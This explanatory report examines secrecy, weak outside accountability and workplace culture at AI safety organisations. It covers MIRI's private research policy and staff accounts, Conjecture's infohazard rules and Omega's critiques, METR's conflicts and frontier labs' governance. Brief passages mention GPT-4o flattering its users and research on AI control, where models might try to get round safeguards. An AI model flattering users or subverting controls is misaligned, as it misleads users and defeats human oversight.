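# Secrecy, Governance and Workplace Culture at AI Safety Organisations: The Criticisms and What They Mean for Trust

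## Which organisations are criticised, and for what

AI safety organisations are those whose stated aims include making advanced artificial intelligence safe. Some are small research charities, some test other people's models, and some are among the most valuable companies in the world. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, made its new research private by default. Since then, former employees, anonymous researchers and journalists have accused several of these organisations of hiding their work, answering to almost nobody outside, and making life hard for staff who disagree. The evidence ranges from contracts and signed testimony to anonymous posts and what insiders told reporters.

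Much of the disputed work is called AI alignment, research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. Alignment failures can be mild, as when OpenAI shipped an update in 2025 that made its model GPT-4o flatter its users. The company's own tests missed the problem, according to *We need to know what's happening with AI*, from the AI news outlet Transformer. Safety researchers most fear failures involving systems that are far more capable than people and have goals that conflict with ours.

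A safety claim is a public statement that a model, practice or organisation meets some standard of safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made one in November 2026, on the day the company's shares began trading. He promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). To check that promise, an outsider would have to know how long the tests ran and whether anyone inside the company thought them too short. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, whether its result holds more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

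Companies make many of their safety claims in two kinds of document. A system card, also called a model card, accompanies a model's release and describes the company's tests and safeguards. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies do not always publish these documents when outsiders expect them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results, and OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, although both companies had promised the Biden White House that they would report on all significant new models. Google's defenders replied that the promise set no deadline. That may be right, but as Transformer observed, for weeks nobody outside Google could tell whether it had tested the model.

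### Nonprofits, evaluators and companies

Research nonprofits depend on gifts and grants. MIRI is the oldest of those discussed here. According to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had given it more than $14.7 million by July 2022. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists other large donors, including the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, the Thiel Foundation and three anonymous cryptocurrency investors.

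Redwood Research is younger and works more closely with industry. It specialises in "AI control", the study of safeguards that should hold even if a model is trying to get round them. According to Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research*, a machine-written reference entry and so a weak source, the organisation was founded in 2021 and has received more than $25 million in grants from Open Philanthropy. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* says that it advises Google DeepMind, Anthropic and governments. Redwood Research's staff profile *Nate Thomas* describes him as board chair, co-founder and former chief executive.

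Conjecture, a London startup, differs from these two in that it did alignment research with investors' money. Its launch notice of April 2022, *We are Conjecture, a new alignment research startup*, named Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour as founders. Its backers included Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed later that year, and the payments entrepreneurs Patrick and John Collison. Leahy announced in March 2026 that the project was coming to an end.

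An evaluator is an outside body that tests a company's models or investigates its incidents. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier companies, which train the most capable models. It does accept large amounts of free model use from them, which it needs for its tests. METR also prototyped the idea of tying safeguards to measured capabilities. Many developers then built this idea into their safety frameworks, so METR now assesses companies whose policies it helped shape.

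In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, a forum post from before METR tightened its rule on donations, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that the evaluator is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Impala's charity-data page, *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, lists her as one of METR's three board members.

Critics also target companies that build the systems they warn about. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI developers to agree limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first, and it has since raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering on record (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut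 after record IPO*). Amodei called the pull between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company", which will now also face pressure from shareholders who want profits.

Google DeepMind began in London in 2010 as DeepMind, and Google bought it in 2014. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded with two others in 2024, is unlike the other builders. In July, Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) described it as "a lab with no product". A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company had raised $7 billion and was perhaps close to showing something.

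OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters oblige directors to weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Both also have an unusual body that holds power alongside or over the ordinary shareholders. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's operating company, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of Anthropic's directors. At the outset, the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described the trust's power as growing in stages.

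| Organisation | Founded | Legal form | Main source of money | Formal overseer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2000 | Nonprofit | Donations and grants | Its own board | Active |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | Nonprofit | Grants, chiefly from Open Philanthropy | Its own board, with a co-founder as chair | Active |
| Conjecture | Late 2021 or early 2022 (accounts differ) | For-profit company | Venture capital | Its own directors | Wind-down announced in March 2026 |
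| METR | 2022, as part of the Alignment Research Center; independent since 2023 | Nonprofit | Donations, none from AI companies | Its own board, which includes the founder | Active |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | Investors and customers | Board of the OpenAI Foundation | Active |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Public benefit corporation | Investors and customers | Seven-person board; the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority | Active; on the Nasdaq since 19 November |
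| Google DeepMind | 2010 | Part of Google | Google | Google's parent company, Alphabet | Active |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | For-profit company | Venture capital and Nvidia | Its own directors | Active; still no product in late August |

In five of these eight rows, the formal overseer is the organisation's own board or directors. Much of the criticism starts with this arrangement, though it is normal for charities and startups.

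### Secrecy, accountability and dissent

Critics often conflate complaints about secret research, weak accountability and a workplace that discourages dissent. It helps to separate them, because evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

When an organisation keeps its research secret, outsiders cannot read what it found or see how it found it. The usual defence is that some research is an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm. The standard example is a method for making a virus more contagious. In AI, the worry is often about a discovery that would help others build powerful systems sooner. The defence is respectable, and even Brundage and colleagues, who want much deeper outside scrutiny of AI companies, accept that many details bearing on safety are legitimately confidential. But outsiders cannot tell whether an organisation is withholding a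 dangerous result, a dull one or nothing at all.

Secrecy can also be selective. Safe Superintelligence has published almost none of its research, yet it gave Nvidia a rare inside look at its progress before Nvidia decided to invest, according to *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃*, a report by 卜 for a Chinese financial news site. There may be good reasons for showing a chip supplier what the public cannot see, but the company chose who got to look, and it did not include the people it says it wants to protect.

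Accountability is weak when nobody outside an organisation can demand answers and impose consequences. MIRI has independent auditors' reports for every year from 2016 to 2025 and names most of its largest donors, which is more than many private companies offer. But auditors check whether the accounts are right, not whether the research was worth the money. To judge that, donors have to rely heavily on what MIRI chooses to tell them. They can stop giving, which is a real consequence, but it is hard to use well when they have little information to judge by.

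The field is also small, so the people best placed to ask hard questions often know one another. Open Philanthropy has funded MIRI and Redwood, and it was the main funder of Transformer when the outlet published an article complaining about secrecy at the AI companies. The article quoted Ajeya Cotra, then an Open Philanthropy officer, who doubted that companies would keep to their safety policies. She now works at METR. Transformer disclosed its funding in the article, and there is nothing wrong with an expert changing jobs, but these ties mean that formally independent checks may be less independent in practice.

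Critics of workplace culture say that staff who see a problem keep quiet about it or leave. Contracts can contribute to this. A non-disclosure agreement forbids revealing confidential information, and technology companies use such agreements routinely. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the other party, even with information that is already public. It is much harder to defend on safety grounds, since criticism of a former employer rarely reveals dangerous information, and this is why OpenAI's exit agreements caused such an outcry in 2024. Staff also face plenty of informal pressure. A manager may treat criticism as disloyalty, or a researcher may worry that the next employer is a friend of the last one. Evidence of such pressure is hard to weigh because people who fear for their careers understandably tend to speak anonymously, which makes exaggeration harder to detect.

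An invented example shows that an organisation can be open about its research without being accountable. Suppose a nonprofit called Lantern has thirty staff and posts every paper online with its code and data. Its board consists of the founder, the founder's brother and the donor who provides nearly all the funding. Anyone who resigns must sign a non-disparagement agreement to receive their last two months' salary. A reviewer who counted papers would call Lantern the most open laboratory in the field, but a researcher with a grievance against the founder would have nobody to take it to. If Lantern then withheld its papers as too dangerous to share, but dropped the exit agreement and gave an outside panel the right to read everything and dismiss the founder, it would become more accountable even though its research was more secret.

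### Why safety organisations face a stricter test

AI safety organisations ask for trust, money and influence over policy on the basis of their concern for the public. This is the main reason to expect more openness from them than from an ordinary software company, which hardly anyone expects to publish its research or let former staff insult it in public. If a safety organisation's concern is weaker than it claims, or its work is less competent, the people who relied on it may never find out.

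Someone who gives $500,000 to a research nonprofit gets no product to try, unlike someone who buys accounting software and learns within a month whether it works. The benefit of the donation, if there is one, is avoiding a disaster decades later. Investors in a company such as Anthropic can at least look at its sales, but sales are poor evidence about safety.

These organisations already have considerable influence over policy. METR gives technical help to the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees the most capable models. Redwood Research worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on a sketch of how a developer might argue that its models cannot subvert the controls on them. The limits that Altman and Brockman want would bind OpenAI's competitors as well as OpenAI. Officials who take such advice have reason to ask what the adviser is withholding and who pays for the advice.

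Transformer reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both described frontier models as "on the cusp" of helping non-experts make biological weapons. A company that gives such a warning cannot easily treat its model testing as a private matter, because most of the people at risk are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complained in the same article that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework".

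A fair objection is that safety organisations often disclose more than ordinary firms do, and critics then use the disclosures against them. A company that publishes its system card three weeks late gets bad press, while one that never promised a system card may escape notice. Barnes volunteered METR's conflicts of interest, which a less candid founder would have left out. If candour brings only punishment, other organisations will learn to say less. The objection is strongest where an organisation has done more than anyone asked of it, and much weaker where it won trust by making a promise, as Google and OpenAI did when they told the White House that they would publish reports on their new models.

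## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's private research and workplace

In November 2018, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced a policy of keeping most of its research private in *2018 update* (2018), a post he put together with colleagues. Most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected the release to make AI safer in some specific way. Soares called such research "nondisclosed-by-default". Computer scientists, by contrast, usually publish by default and routinely post papers online before anyone has reviewed them.

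MIRI was the first prominent AI research group to go this far, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because the field would learn what effects it had. OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, and Conjecture later wrote its own information-hazard policy.

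### What the rule covered

The private work was mainly a group of projects that MIRI had begun in 2017. Soares described them only in outline and said that MIRI would not share the technical details any time soon. Most modern AI relies on gradient descent, a procedure that gradually adjusts a neural network's settings to reduce its errors. MIRI feared that systems built this way would be too opaque to align, so its researchers looked for a different foundation that people could understand from the start. They wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell.

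He did not name a committee to decide what to release or set a date for reviewing old results. He wanted to keep the option of sharing a finding with a few careful groups outside MIRI without making it public.

The rule had exceptions. MIRI continued to publish some of its older, more mathematical work, known as Agent Foundations, on how a machine could reason about a world that contains the machine itself. One recruit, who had just finished an internship at OpenAI, announced on joining that their research would remain public by default. A commenter who defended the policy took it to mean that people on a project could publish their work without any bureaucracy if they all thought it should obviously be public.

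### Could the research have been dangerous?

MIRI worried that research meant to make AI safer might also make it more powerful. Soares explained the problem with two examples from mathematics. In interval arithmetic, a computer keeps an upper and a lower bound for each number, so that the user knows how large the rounding errors can be. This makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing the method carries no risk. Probability theory is a harder case, because it was central to how people discovered machine learning, even though an engineer can build a program that recognises cats without thinking much about it.

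Soares thought MIRI should share its insights as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, but that publishing them might bring forward the machines it feared if they were like probability theory. He favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time, because he thought it very hard to tell in advance which other ideas an insight would lead to.

This argument has some merit, because an organisation can publish a secret idea later but cannot take back a published one. But it would also justify secrecy for almost any basic research, since almost any of it might turn out like probability theory, and few people think mathematicians should keep their theorems secret. The case for secrecy depends on how likely the harm is, and Soares himself gave reasons to think it unlikely. He wrote that machine-learning researchers were not using MIRI's published theories and that most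 outsiders would find the new work only of academic interest.

He also quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, on MIRI's handling of logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. She wrote that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to check that the result was harmless before releasing it, although it involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering.

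Soares conceded that the danger would be smaller if very capable AI arrived soon, because existing methods would probably produce it and MIRI's new foundations would come too late to help anyone build it faster. He didn't want a policy that was safe only in that case, because his colleagues disagreed about the timing. This was reasonable in 2018. Since then, neural networks trained by gradient descent have driven most of the progress in AI. MIRI's alternative never got far enough to compete with them, so the secrecy probably prevented little harm.

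### Does secrecy help people think?

Soares also made an argument that does not depend on the research being dangerous. He wrote that researchers who expect to share their ideas flinch away from any they have not yet checked for danger, so they avoid a wide range of ideas that are "only probably safe" and may include the insights they need. MIRI had tried closed retreats and rooms, where everyone knew that nothing could be shared outside without a long and irritating process, and researchers reported that their brainstorming ranged further. A commenter recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing defences in public in case they give somebody ideas.

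The evidence for this is weak. It consists of what a few people who already favoured secrecy said about how their own conversations felt, and Soares did not compare what the open and closed sessions produced. People can enjoy brainstorming that produces nothing useful. The benefit also depends on colleagues being able to talk freely with each other in private, which at least one former researcher says they could not always do.

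MIRI also hoped that keeping its research private would save time. Soares compared its early research to the laboratory notebooks of Michael Faraday, the physicist who explored electricity and magnetism largely by intuition. Most scientists did well to wait until James Clerk Maxwell had turned the notebooks into a few equations.

The years when MIRI published openly lend this some support. One long-time follower recalled that it had once prepared a stack of formal papers for a conference in Puerto Rico, in case a field formed around them, and that hardly anybody read them or built on them. But Soares himself pointed out earlier in the post that Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday. He also wrote that the researchers behind logical induction became less confused by writing the paper. If writing clarifies researchers' own thinking, a team that stops writing also loses some of that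 clarity.

Soares acknowledged that he expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to attract researchers, get useful criticism from scientists elsewhere, and show donors that the work deserved their money. He still predicted that, on the whole, the policy would speed up the research significantly.

Hiring held up better than he feared. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported three new research staff since the 2017 fundraiser, including Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer. By late 2019 the research team had grown by eight and a ninth person was about to start, close to the two-year goal of around ten. Outside criticism was harder to replace. Kmett later explained that he worked "around the edges" of MIRI partly because some of his projects needed a lot more outside feedback than he could get working in private.

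### What donors could see

Some donors had trouble judging MIRI even before the announcement. A pseudonymous reviewer published a yearly comparison of AI safety charities' research and budgets. In *2018 AI safety literature review and charity*, which covered work from 2017, the reviewer noticed that MIRI was posting many of its results on a specialist web forum instead of in papers. MIRI's research was possibly speeding up if the forum posts were counted, but it was having "something of a 'down year'" if only papers were. The reviewer warned that valuable work might become "increasingly illegible from the outside", which would hurt donors and people hoping to enter the field.

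Open Philanthropy had recently awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because one of its reviewers admired MIRI's published paper on logical induction. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's grant-making on technical AI research, was more sceptical. In a public assessment, he put the chance that MIRI's theoretical programme would be very helpful at about 10 per cent. Neither judgment would have been possible if MIRI had kept the research private.

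In the 2019 comparison, the reviewer said they had given to MIRI for many years but could no longer do so "in good faith" because it disclosed so little. The reviewer listed some less flattering explanations for the silence. MIRI might have failed to produce anything worth publishing, its staff might enjoy believing that they had exciting secrets, or they might be doing something bad and hoping not to get caught. The reviewer acknowledged that the staff seemed intelligent and probably believed in their work, but added that plenty of talented, reclusive teams have spent years on something pointless. MIRI was also rich by the standards of the field, which was another reason to give elsewhere.

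One commenter made a decent defence of MIRI's policy, pointing out that hardly anybody had checked its work when it was open. The few outsiders who engaged with it mostly said they could not see why it would succeed, and that kind of criticism doesn't catch precise mistakes. On this view, the policy removed less scrutiny than its critics supposed.

Another commenter, whose own research MIRI funded, argued that donors can simply judge an organisation by the work it publishes. A charity that spends some of its money on administration may still be the best one to support, and the same might be true of one that spends some on private research.

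That comparison does not work for MIRI, because its private research was more than a modest overhead and its public research was not a fair sample of the whole. *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) describes the projects begun in 2017 as MIRI's largest focus over the preceding few years, and says its public work was, as a rule, "unrepresentative of our research as a whole". A donor who admired MIRI's published mathematics was therefore largely funding other work.

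### A failure that outsiders could not examine

In the same update, from December 2020, Soares wrote that the private programme had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. A year earlier, MIRI had reported "steady progress" but also disappointment at the concrete results. By the time of the 2020 update, some staff were leaving, some were trying to rescue parts of the work, and others had moved on to different experiments.

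Part of the trouble was that MIRI's leaders felt they were moving too slowly, given how soon they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. This casts some doubt on Soares's prediction that secrecy would speed the research up, but doesn't refute it, since the project might have gone even more slowly in the open. Still, two years of the policy had produced no gain that an outsider could identify.

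Soares did not know why the programme had failed. He thought that MIRI might have carried it out badly, that the problem might be too hard, or that the underlying theory might be wrong. Another group might want to try again if MIRI had carried out a good theory badly, but should avoid the approach if the theory was flawed. The update gave no technical details, so outsiders could not help to work out which explanation was right. A reader who spotted a flaw in 2018 might have saved MIRI two years, though there is no way to know whether such a reader existed.

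Ordinary laboratories also keep quiet about failed projects, and MIRI at least announced this one. In the discussion of the 2019 charity comparison, a defender of MIRI had described a worst case in which it would admit after about five years that it had long been losing faith in its research. In fact, supporters learned of the failure within about a year of MIRI's last moderately hopeful report.

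MIRI had also received strong support in 2020, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy and $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It held no formal fundraiser that winter, saying it would make its case to donors when its plans were more solid.

### From private research to public campaigning

After two more years of looking for better plans, MIRI changed its strategy. In *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* (2024), its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that MIRI now thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It would put most of its effort into policy and communications, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress toward AI that is smarter than people. Bourgon gave two main reasons. OpenAI's recent models were more impressive than some at MIRI had expected, which made them more pessimistic about how few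 advances remained before a catastrophic AI. But the public and politicians had reacted to warnings about extinction more sensibly than MIRI expected, which gave it a little more hope for an agreement.

MIRI had changed direction before. Its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, but Yudkowsky abandoned that belief within a few years. The new plan still differed sharply from MIRI's position in 2018, when Soares wrote that it was "simply and only" trying to make research progress and would leave persuasion to others.

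One MIRI staff member disagreed in a note attached to Bourgon's update, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term. The staff member added that government advisers and AI companies needed solid technical arguments more than public appeals built on philosophy.

MIRI's campaigning is easier to inspect than its secret research because anyone can read and judge what is published. In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI's governance researchers released a draft international agreement.

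MIRI's earlier record came up again in December 2025, when MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It sought $6 million, including up to $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and end it with $10 million in reserve.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do good as efficiently as possible, a reader asked for a concrete list of MIRI's outputs and budgets for the past several years. The reader accepted that some projects might be too dangerous to describe, but said MIRI could still give the hours worked, the general type of project and whether it was still running.

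A MIRI employee replied that fear of speeding up AI explained less of the lack of detail than people thought. That fear was why MIRI had closed its research, but it published no exhaustive lists of outputs and costs because it wanted the freedom to try unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without having to justify every one. Some donors were happy to fund that. Others wanted to know what their money would buy, and the employee said that they should give less of it to MIRI.

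The reader replied that other charities also change their plans and run odd projects, but still have to tell donors which of them worked. Speaking personally, the employee then named the older mathematical research and the book as clear successes, and said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". This may not be the programme that Soares wrote off in December 2020, since the dates do not quite match, and outsiders cannot tell without a list of projects. The employee also regretted having no comparison that would help an outsider evaluate MIRI's future projects.

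These answers were candid, and donors who dislike them can decline to give. They also limit how much secrecy the information-hazard argument can justify. Suppose a laboratory reported that four people had spent eighteen months and $2 million on a new kind of training method, then abandoned it. Nobody could build a dangerous machine from that report. By its own employee's account, MIRI withheld such facts mostly because it preferred flexibility, which is a much weaker reason than the risk of human extinction.

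### Taylor's account of working at MIRI

Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, before Soares announced the new policy. In October 2021 she published a first-hand account under her own name, describing events that were by then at least four years old. Former colleagues and others dispute important parts of it. It appeared a few days after Zoe Curzi's account of Leverage Research, a nonprofit in the same social circles that studied psychology and tried to make people more capable.

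Curzi described an organisation with a plan to save the world, where a supervisor privately called the founder perhaps the best philosopher who had ever lived. Trainers did intimate psychological work on people they lived with or whose funding they helped decide. Curzi wrote that people signed an unofficial agreement not to speak badly of the organisation when they left. It took her years to trust her own judgment again.

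Other accounts of Leverage were more favourable. One former participant wrote that it had both harmed and helped them, and that the benefits clearly outweighed the harms, but added that their experience might be unusual. That December, Leverage's former head of operations published a long defence of its attempt to do something hard.

Taylor argued in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that most of what people found bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that taught reasoning techniques at workshops. Salamon led CFAR while sitting on MIRI's board, and the two organisations ran workshops together to find recruits.

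Taylor wrote that MIRI became very secretive in 2017, as its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. Many researchers had secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. She and others were told not even to ask colleagues what they were working on, because a colleague with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to describe their own work to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects.

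The fear of speeding up AI also extended beyond technical results. Taylor doubted that AGI was near, and she says people tried hard to change her mind and told her that she was endangering the world by discussing AI openly, even in the abstract. They discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive, arguing that an honest conversation about it would make it arrive sooner. Someone in the community told her that she could hold her view only if she thought she reasoned better than Yudkowsky. She later added a note saying that Yudkowsky himself would reject this kind of argument.

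Taylor linked these conditions to severe psychological strain in herself and others. She suggested that a person who spends more than a year hearing that an ordinary blog post might help destroy the world may well come to fear what their own small actions could do. She also felt increasingly that she had special skills and that solving alignment was uniquely her job.

Work and private life overlapped. Much of her social life was within the community, where people often tried to "debug" one another, meaning to find and correct faults in each other's thinking. Senior people usually did the debugging and rarely let their juniors debug them, so advice about someone's character could also be a way to exercise power.

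Taylor's account of MIRI as an employer was mixed. She did some of her best research there and did not regret choosing it over Google or a university. She never had an overbooked calendar, and nobody pressed her to sign a non-disclosure agreement when she left, although she wrote that MIRI had pressed people to sign one years earlier during a legal dispute. She rejected "cult" as the main complaint because ordinary companies can do similar damage. She also acknowledged that some of the people she had in mind never worked for MIRI or CFAR, which makes it hard to hold either organisation responsible for what happened to them.

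MIRI had described its workplace quite differently in the 2018 announcement, where Soares told applicants that it placed a high value on weekends, holidays and avoiding burnout. The 2020 update, however, reported that many researchers had lived and worked together in small rural groups during the pandemic, found this surprisingly productive and wanted to keep some of it. People can thrive in such an arrangement, but anyone who falls out with their colleagues has very few places to go.

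### The dispute over causes and secrecy

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and popular blogger, wrote the most influential reply beneath Taylor's essay. He blamed the worst of the strain on a separate social circle that was hostile to MIRI and CFAR. He said Taylor had belonged to this circle, and in his view she had left out the most important fact. He admitted that he did not have hard evidence for every point, and he later added that the person at the centre of the circle rejected his account. Taylor replied that Alexander was crediting one person with astonishing power over other people's minds, the sort of belief that commenters found absurd when people at Leverage held it.

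Readers largely sided with Alexander. Taylor reported in a follow-up essay, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), that her first essay had more than 200 points in the forum's voting before he commented. It had since fallen to 61, while his comment had reached 382. Votes show what a community finds convincing, and this community had an obvious interest in the answer. Neither votes nor an argument among acquaintances on a forum can establish what caused anyone's distress.

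Someone on her former employer's side replied to one of Taylor's posts, calling many of her claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". They asked for her consent before criticising her in public, and wished her well. Taylor had also reported hearing that MIRI already knew of a workable design for AGI, and that she could come up with one herself on short notice just by thinking about it. A commenter doubted that this was a fair summary of the conversations. It would mean that MIRI believed in 2017 that people could build AGI with existing techniques and no new breakthroughs.

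The comparison with Leverage annoyed a lot of people. One commenter, who had worked for both MIRI and CFAR but never as core staff, and had been close friends with about half of CFAR's employees, felt something close to anger at how the essay had affected the conversation about Leverage. Another, who had spent days talking to people about Leverage, found its secrecy and fear of leaks far worse than anything they had seen elsewhere in the community. Others objected that MIRI and CFAR had quite different cultures, so a bad experience at one was poor evidence about the other.

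Taylor's report of the secrecy rule is easier to assess than her account of causes, because it concerns instructions that she says she received. Some commenters thought the rule was ordinary. One wrote that anyone who works on classified government projects may have to hide a project from colleagues in the same small group, or even deny that it exists, but this commenter did not know how MIRI applied its rule. Another had the impression that many researchers liked the secrecy because saying nothing is simpler than keeping track of what they may say. Taylor replied that the rule was compulsory.

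She agreed that colleagues may sometimes need to keep secrets from each other, but objected that this rule hid almost nothing of value. If researchers may say "I have a secret project" but not what it is, the idea stays safe and their colleagues know that something is being withheld. MIRI's rule additionally concealed only who had a secret project, and knowing that would hardly help anyone build an AI. She inferred that the rule's real effect, and perhaps its purpose, was to isolate people from one another. Her inference about purpose goes further than her evidence, since anxious managers often write clumsy rules. But her criticism of the rule itself is convincing, and nobody in the exchange explained what the extra concealment was for.

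The rule also weakened MIRI's own case for secrecy. Soares argued in 2018 that a closed organisation lets its researchers share ideas with each other first and worry about publication later, but researchers who may not ask what their colleagues are doing get little of that benefit. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* similarly argues for gathering the best researchers in one organisation that is open internally but closed to outsiders, and finds that MIRI fell short of this. Taylor left before the formal policy began, so her testimony cannot show whether MIRI became more open internally afterwards.

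The comparison with classified work leaves out oversight. A scientist at an American weapons laboratory who thinks a secret programme is failing can complain to an inspector general cleared to read the files. A MIRI researcher with the same worry could go to an executive or to MIRI's own board.

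## The anonymous critiques of Conjecture and Redwood Research

In 2023 a small group calling itself "Omega" posted long critiques on the Effective Altruism Forum of Redwood Research in March and Conjecture in June. Omega chose AI safety organisations that had received more than $10 million a year, and left out MIRI and OpenAI because others had already criticised them at length (*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, 2023).

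Two technical safety researchers, one with more than four years' experience and one junior, wrote the first post with others who had spent a lot of time in the San Francisco Bay Area's AI safety community. They wrote that signing their names would be "professionally unwise", and warned readers not to assume that they were unbiased or had nothing to gain. They sent each organisation a draft before publishing, and printed Conjecture's reply in full beneath their post.

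### How Conjecture kept its secrets

Conjecture wrote down its secrecy rules in much more detail than MIRI did. Its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) covered only information that could bring AGI closer, and expressly excluded information that would merely embarrass the company. The obvious examples were code and techniques for training neural networks faster. When others had already published such techniques, staff also had to hide the company's interest in them, because that interest might draw attention to them.

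Conjecture classed every project as secret, private or public. When a project began, its leader met the company's "infohazard coordinator", Connor Leahy, the chief executive. They went through what the project covered, what was already in writing and who needed to know, and then chose one of the three levels. Anyone could ask for a project to be secret, and Leahy had to justify refusing. Any new project that might conceivably make AI more capable was supposed to start as secret.

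Each secret project had a list of who knew about it and any details they could share more widely. Team members were supposed to talk about the work and avoid writing about it where possible. A member who wanted to bring in a colleague asked the project leader and then told the rest of the team. If anyone objected, Leahy decided. He could also veto a newcomer whom the whole team wanted.

Staff could discuss a private project with particular groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or at another alignment organisation. A project could move from secret to private only if Leahy and every member of the team agreed. Making it public required approval from all the members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture suggested Eliezer Yudkowsky as one of these outsiders, but had not confirmed anyone when it published the policy.

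Anyone who leaked a secret on purpose would lose their job immediately. Leahy would judge whether a leak was deliberate, unless he was the suspect, in which case his co-founder Gabriel Alfour would.

Conjecture justified its secrecy with simple arithmetic. Suppose each of thirty people has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the company's secrets. If they act independently, the chance that all thirty do so is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21 per cent. Even at 99 per cent each, the chance is only 74 per cent. This is a good reason to tell few people a dangerous secret, but it doesn't show that any particular secret is dangerous.

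In some ways the policy was better than MIRI's. Staff could tell each other that they had a secret project, which Jessica Taylor thought MIRI should have allowed. Conjecture also published the rules so that outsiders could hold it to them, and was frank about the emotional strain on its staff, most of whom were immigrants, generally young, and socialised mostly with colleagues. The company considered making sure nobody worked only on secret projects, and letting a trusted friend know the outline of a project, but it guaranteed neither.

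Omega objected mainly that the policy concentrated knowledge in one person. Staff might not know that some projects existed, so they could not tell whether the company was adding to the danger it wanted to reduce. When Conjecture first published the policy, a friendly commenter had suggested that a second person should know every secret, because otherwise Leahy would have nobody to discuss the whole strategy with. Omega also understood that Leahy, or a majority of the owners, could overturn the rules.

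Outsiders could see little of Conjecture's main research plan. In late 2022 the company switched to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build limited AI systems that reason in humanlike ways, but it withheld details under the policy. Readers asked for a concrete research path and had received no answer by the time of Omega's post. Omega suggested that Conjecture could show the details to a few trusted researchers, which would have risked little. In its reply, Conjecture complained that the critique did not engage with its current direction, which was a bit unfair because the company was withholding so much about that direction.

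### The case against Conjecture

In the June instalment of *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, Omega judged that Conjecture's combined public research would not meet the standard of a workshop paper, which is lower than that of a full conference paper. By then the company had raised roughly $10 million and grown from four people to at least 22. Anyone can read the research and disagree, so the critics' anonymity matters little here. Conjecture agreed that its output had been weak and noted that it had already said so publicly.

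One commenter thought the comparison was unfair because Conjecture was making long-shot bets. It tried an idea for about two weeks, wrote up the preliminary results and moved on if they were not promising enough. Such research looks poor until something works, and the commenter feared critics would push the field towards small, safe projects. The commenter also knew independent researchers who had changed direction because of Conjecture's early findings.

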